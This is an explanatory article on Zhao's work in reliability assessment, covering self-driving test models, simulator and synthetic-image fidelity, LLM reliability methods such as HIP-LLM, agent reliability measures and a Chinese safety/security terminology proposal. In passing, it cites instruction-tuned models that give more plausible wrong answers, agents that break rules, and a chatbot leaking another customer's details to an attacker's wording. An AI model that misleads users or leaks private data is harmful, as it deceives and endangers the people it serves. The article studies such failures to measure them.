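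The paper also compares how well the two approaches find faults, using a model that Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini published for ordinary software in 1998. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has one fault, which occurs in only one kind of scenario and causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios on the road. If the testers run 1,000 tests, taking scenarios as they come up on the road, they have a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.999^1,000). They could instead divide driving into ten kinds of scenario and run 100 tests of each.

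If the faulty kind makes up 1% of driving, the car fails in one of every ten such scenarios. The 100 tests then have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of missing the fault (0.9^100), so scenario testing is far better than road testing. If the faulty kind makes up half of all driving, the car fails in only one of every 500 such scenarios. The 100 tests then have an 82% chance of missing the fault (0.998^100), and road testing would have been better, because 90% of the scenario tests covered scenarios where this fault never appears.

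If the fault is spread evenly over all kinds of scenario, selected tests are better only when they trigger it more often than ordinary driving does. These examples show that scenario testing is not always more effective, but they do not predict which approach will work better in a real test programme. The model has a single fault, which engineers repair perfectly once they find it. Testers who know which scenarios are common could also divide their tests more sensibly. The paper presents its models as a proof of concept, and leaves open whether a scenario is the right unit to count and how to keep the operational profile up to date as roads change.

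### Simulators and artificial images

Most scenario tests take place in simulators, which adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether simulated and road tests give similar failure estimates. In their illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and meets the requirement.

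The authors then estimated the simulator's near-miss rate at between 2.7% and 3.0% from a further 50,000 simulated scenarios. This estimate is that precise only for the simulator, because the check allowed a difference of up to two percentage points from the road estimate. The method is even less informative about rare crashes, because a small road sample will usually contain none. The authors accept that a poor simulator could therefore pass the check, and that assessors also need evidence about the quality of its physical models.

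Zhao has also co-written two papers on the fidelity of individual synthetic images, both with other first authors. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) distinguish four kinds of fidelity. An artificial image can match a real one in its pixels, in a neural network's internal features, in the network's output, or in the safety problems it reveals. For the last kind, a detector that misses a nearby car in the real image should also miss it in the artificial one, while a mistake about a very distant car does not matter.

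Cheng and colleagues tested three detectors on artificial versions of 90 real road images. They reduced one detector's safety-relevant mismatches from 130 to 105 by adjusting contrast, brightness and sharpness. They chose and tested the settings on the same 90 images, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

In *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, with Zhao as last author, used 2,126 pairs of images and kept 425 pairs for testing. They compared the parts of each image that determined the network's output, because a network can give the same answer to both images for different reasons. In a trial on one pair, they adjusted the artificial image to make a road-detection network's outputs for the two images match more closely. The output error fell by 74%, but the difference between the parts that determined the output grew by 16%.

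Including the decisive parts in the adjustment reduced the average difference on the test images for all three networks. The reduction was 0.064 for steering but only 0.008 for lane detection, where a tenth of the pairs used to set the thresholds had differences above 0.58. The measure also depends on the technique that identifies the decisive parts, which produces somewhat different results each time it runs.

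## Large language models and the words for safety

In 2026, Zhao argued that any claim about how reliable a large language model (LLM) is must specify who will use it and for what. People usually compare LLMs, the programs behind chatbots, by their benchmark scores, where a score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model got right. A reliability claim gives the probability that a service will do what its users need in future without failing. A benchmark score supports such a claim only if the benchmark resembles the users' own tasks, or if somebody can justify a method of extrapolating from the benchmark to those tasks.

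Users also differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models adapted to follow instructions were right more often but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. A pharmacist who would rather have no answer than a wrong one could be worse off with such a model, despite its higher accuracy.

### Finding faults and accepting a system

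In debug testing, testers deliberately pick hard or suspicious cases to find faults that engineers can then remove. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

Success at debugging is little help in deciding whether to accept a system. A team could remove a hundred of the "5,000-year faults" in Adams's IBM data and its users would hardly notice. Benchmarks made of difficult, hand-picked tasks are closer to debug testing, so a score on one may not show how often a system will fail in use.

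Testers can still use hard cases to estimate reliability if they correct for how often those cases occur. In an invented example, half the test conversations for a support chatbot are about disputed refunds. The chatbot fails in 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, so it fails 5.25% of the tests overall. If only 1% of real conversations are about disputed refunds, its failure rate in use is about 0.6%. The correction doesn't account for kinds of conversation that the testers left out.

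### HIP-LLM

Zhao's group had already proposed a way to account for usage in the estimate. HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published in November 2025, estimates the probability that an LLM will complete its next n tasks without failure. HIP stands for hierarchical imprecise probability. Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

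The assessor first sorts tasks into broad domains and narrower subdomains. The researchers used two domains, coding and reasoning. The coding subdomains were basic Python problems and data-science problems. The reasoning subdomains were BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. The researchers ran each task in a fresh session and counted the successes in each subdomain.

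HIP-LLM treats the domains as independent, but uses results from one subdomain to inform the estimates for others in the same domain. In effect, it adds imaginary results to the real ones. Suppose an assessor expects a model to succeed on 90% of reasoning tasks, and gives this belief the weight of 30 tasks. If the model completes 8 of 10 tasks in a new subdomain, the estimate is (8 + 27) / (10 + 30), or 87.5%. If it completes 800 of 1,000, the estimate is 80.3%, because the data outweigh the belief. In the full method, the assessor is unsure of both the 90% and the 30, and results from the whole domain update them.

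The next step is to weight the subdomains by the operational profile. If wᵢ is the share of a user's tasks that fall in subdomain i, and θᵢ is the model's chance of success there, then

p = Σ wᵢ · θᵢ

is its chance of success on the next task, and pⁿ is its chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure.

The mix of tasks matters a great deal for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. For a user whose reading tasks are 90% like BoolQ and 10% like RACE-H, the weighted average of the two scores is 87%. For a user with the opposite mix, it is 59%. The chance of ten successes in a row is about 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two tests, so its average falls only from 89% to 85% between the same two users.

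Neither mix comes from measurements of real users. For its main results, the paper weights each benchmark in proportion to its size, so reading makes up 85% of the work. It presents these weights as a stand-in and leaves measuring real use to others.

In the last step, an assessor who cannot defend a single prior can give ranges for its settings, and HIP-LLM reports the lowest and highest results it finds across them. Conservative Bayesian inference has a similar aim but gives an answer that is provably the worst possible. HIP-LLM tries a finite number of combinations, 160 per domain in the main experiments, so it could miss the true extremes.

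The ranges can also include beliefs the assessor does not hold. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. The prior's average is a / (a + b), and the authors set the range of a to 8–18 and the range of b to 2–4. Pairing 8 with 2 gives 80%, and 18 with 2 gives 90%, but 8 with 4 gives 67%, which this assessor would reject.

### How it compares with earlier methods

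Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare HIP-LLM with two earlier statistical methods. Miller's 2024 report for Anthropic uses classical statistics to put error bars on benchmark scores, and adjusts the error bars when questions come in related groups. HiBayES, published by Luettgau and colleagues in 2025, is Bayesian and shares information between subdomains much as HIP-LLM does. According to the HIP-LLM paper, both methods assume that the benchmark represents real use, estimate only the chance of failing a single task, and do not use what the assessor already knows.

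The difference over single tasks is smaller than it looks, because anyone who assumes independent tasks can also raise the success rates from HiBayES to the nth power. HIP-LLM's real additions are the explicit weights and the sets of priors, and the priors matter less as the data grow.

HIP-LLM is not consistently more accurate than simpler methods. In simulations of a model with a true success rate of 0.586, HIP-LLM's range of errors overlapped with the errors of the simpler methods when samples were small. With larger samples and a slightly wrong operational profile, HIP-LLM was off by about 0.010 and each simpler method by less than 0.003.

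Some of the printed results cannot be right. In two of the three large-sample comparisons, HIP-LLM's median lies below the lower bound of its own 90% interval. The text also ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, although GPT-4o scored 55.2% and the other two scored 82.0% and 85.9%. These errors do not undermine the formulas, but the paper's rankings are not a reliable basis for choosing a model until the authors correct them.

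### Conversations and agents

The main limit of HIP-LLM is that it assumes tasks are independent and each starts in a fresh session. It therefore does not cover long conversations in which earlier answers affect later ones, or agents with memory, which are LLM-based programs that act through other software and carry the results of one step into the next.

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, July 2026) drops the assumption that tasks within one conversation are independent. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which a conversation is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own success rates, and the state can change from one task to the next.

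Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of conversations are in a good state, where the model succeeds on 99% of tasks, and 20% are in a bad state, where it succeeds on 54%. Its overall success rate is 90%. If tasks were independent, it would have a 35% chance of completing ten in a row. If each conversation stays in one state throughout, the chance is 72%, because most failures are concentrated in the bad conversations. Dependence makes long failure-free runs more likely in this case, but it weakens the test evidence. An assessor who tests the model in a single long conversation will probably get a good one and conclude that the model succeeds 99% of the time.

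Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 one continuous conversation for each domain. Allowing more than one state improved predictions of later results for Claude on reasoning and for GPT-5.2 on coding. The researchers conclude that ignoring dependence may lead to overconfident estimates. However, one conversation per domain gives little evidence about how conversations differ. The main task order also came from the benchmarks rather than from real users, and neighbouring benchmark tasks can be similarly difficult, which would look like a lasting state even if the model had no memory.

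Researchers at Princeton University have tested agents directly, but with a different definition of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing each time, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

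They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Most models handled deliberately introduced technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

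One of the Princeton researchers' consistency measures is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while an agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate reliability from accuracy, but under Zhao's definition an agent that always fails has a reliability of zero. Developers can use the Princeton scores to see what needs fixing, but the scores don't measure how likely a particular user's next job is to succeed, because they don't account for how often that user needs each kind of task.

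### What a reliability claim would take

Zhao illustrates a user-specific claim with a customer-support chatbot that answers billing questions but cannot change anyone's account. Under a hypothetical threshold, the company should accept a version of the chatbot only with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, revealing private account details, and telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it isn't.

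If no test conversation ends in a serious failure, the company needs 119 conversations, the smallest n for which 0.975ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If it decides in advance to tolerate one serious failure, it needs 188. These numbers are far smaller than the millions of miles that a self-driving car needs, because the target is much looser. Even so, a good chatbot could easily fail the test. One that fails seriously in only 1% of conversations has about a 30% chance of getting through 119 without a serious failure.

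The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and typical of real use, and that the company recognises every serious failure. Zhao sets out a research programme in six parts, most of which deal with assumptions like these.

1. Define the claim. The company has to decide when a conversation begins and ends, and whether handing the customer to a human counts as a success.
2. Learn the operational profile. Company records can show which problems customers raise and how often. Where records are sparse, the assessor can use a range of plausible profiles.
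3. Grade the failures and check the judges. Experts would audit some of the verdicts given by an automated judge. If the judge misses half of all serious failures, the company has to show that the recorded rate is below 1.25%, which takes 239 conversations with no recorded failure.
4. Measure probabilistic robustness within each kind of request. Customers put the same complaint in many ways. In a 2024 study that Zhao cites, Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of a prompt and saw the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, differ by up to 76 percentage points. Testers also need to know which wordings customers actually use.
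5. Model the dependence between conversations. Suppose 120 test conversations concern only 12 billing incidents, and all the conversations about one incident succeed or fail together. A chatbot with a serious-failure rate of 2.5% would then have a 74% chance of passing, not 5%.
6. Combine all this into an estimate with an expiry date. The company should record which changes to the model, its instructions, the customers or the judge would require a new assessment.

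Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the six parts together, and his paper has no data from a working service. A convincing test would be to make such a claim about a real chatbot and then count its failures in later use. He also accepts that the data will sometimes fit several models of reliability. The assessor should then give a conservative bound or say that the evidence does not support the claim. Agents would need further work, because an agent can do damage during a task and still give the right final answer.

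### Safety, security and *anquan*

Even if the company could show that serious failures are rare, it would not have shown that the chatbot is safe or secure. Reliability means doing the required job without failure. Safety means freedom from intolerable harm, and security means protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. A chatbot that fails to answer half the questions it gets is unreliable but may harm nobody, while one that answers 999 questions in 1,000 correctly is unsafe if the remaining answer gets someone killed. Security also differs from reliability because attackers look for inputs that cause failures, rather than choosing them at random from the operational profile. If one wording in a million makes a chatbot reveal another customer's details, ordinary customers will almost never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

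Chinese technical writing usually uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. In May 2026, Zhao proposed in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that computer scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use 安保 (*anbao*) for security (Zhao, 2026).

He begins with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and criminal misuse. Translating both names with *anquan* hides the change. It also turns "safety-security co-assurance", the practice of coordinating the evidence for both properties, into "*anquan*-*anquan*" co-assurance.

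His more practical argument is about assurance cases. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its self-driving car has a safeguard against every hazard it has identified. An attacker might bypass the check on software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security problem would defeat the safety claim. Zhao argues that if the documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete without asking for evidence about the update check.

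This could happen, but he gives no example of it and no measure of how often the shared word causes mistakes. English-speaking engineers have always had separate words for safety and security, yet some still needed the slogan he quotes, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". A separate word would make it easier for reviewers to ask about security, but they would still have to think of asking.

Zhao prefers *anbao* because Chinese speakers already use it for protecting people and institutions, and because it combines easily with other words. The alternative 安防 (*anfang*) suggests cameras and door locks, and 保密性 (*baomixing*) covers only confidentiality.

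The objection he takes most seriously is that the old usage is too well established to change. *Anquan* appears in China's cybersecurity law, in national standards and in the Chinese name of his own school at Wuhan. He would leave official names alone and start with new papers, textbooks and project documents, which could give both the official term and the new one. He also thinks the old usage makes change more urgent, because the ambiguity gets built into forms, checklists and databases, where nobody can explain which meaning applies. If *anbao* doesn't help, he expects it to disappear. For some years, though, readers would face two Chinese terms for cybersecurity, sometimes in the same paper.

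Zhao argues that *anbao* suits attacks on cars, factories and infrastructure because the word has public associations. Some readers will think it sounds more like guarding buildings than computing, but Zhao replies that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing.

Zhao argues that although safety and security are closely connected, engineers have to distinguish a safety problem from a security problem before they can work out how one leads to the other. He compares this to medicine, where causes, symptoms and treatments are also connected but doctors still need to tell them apart.
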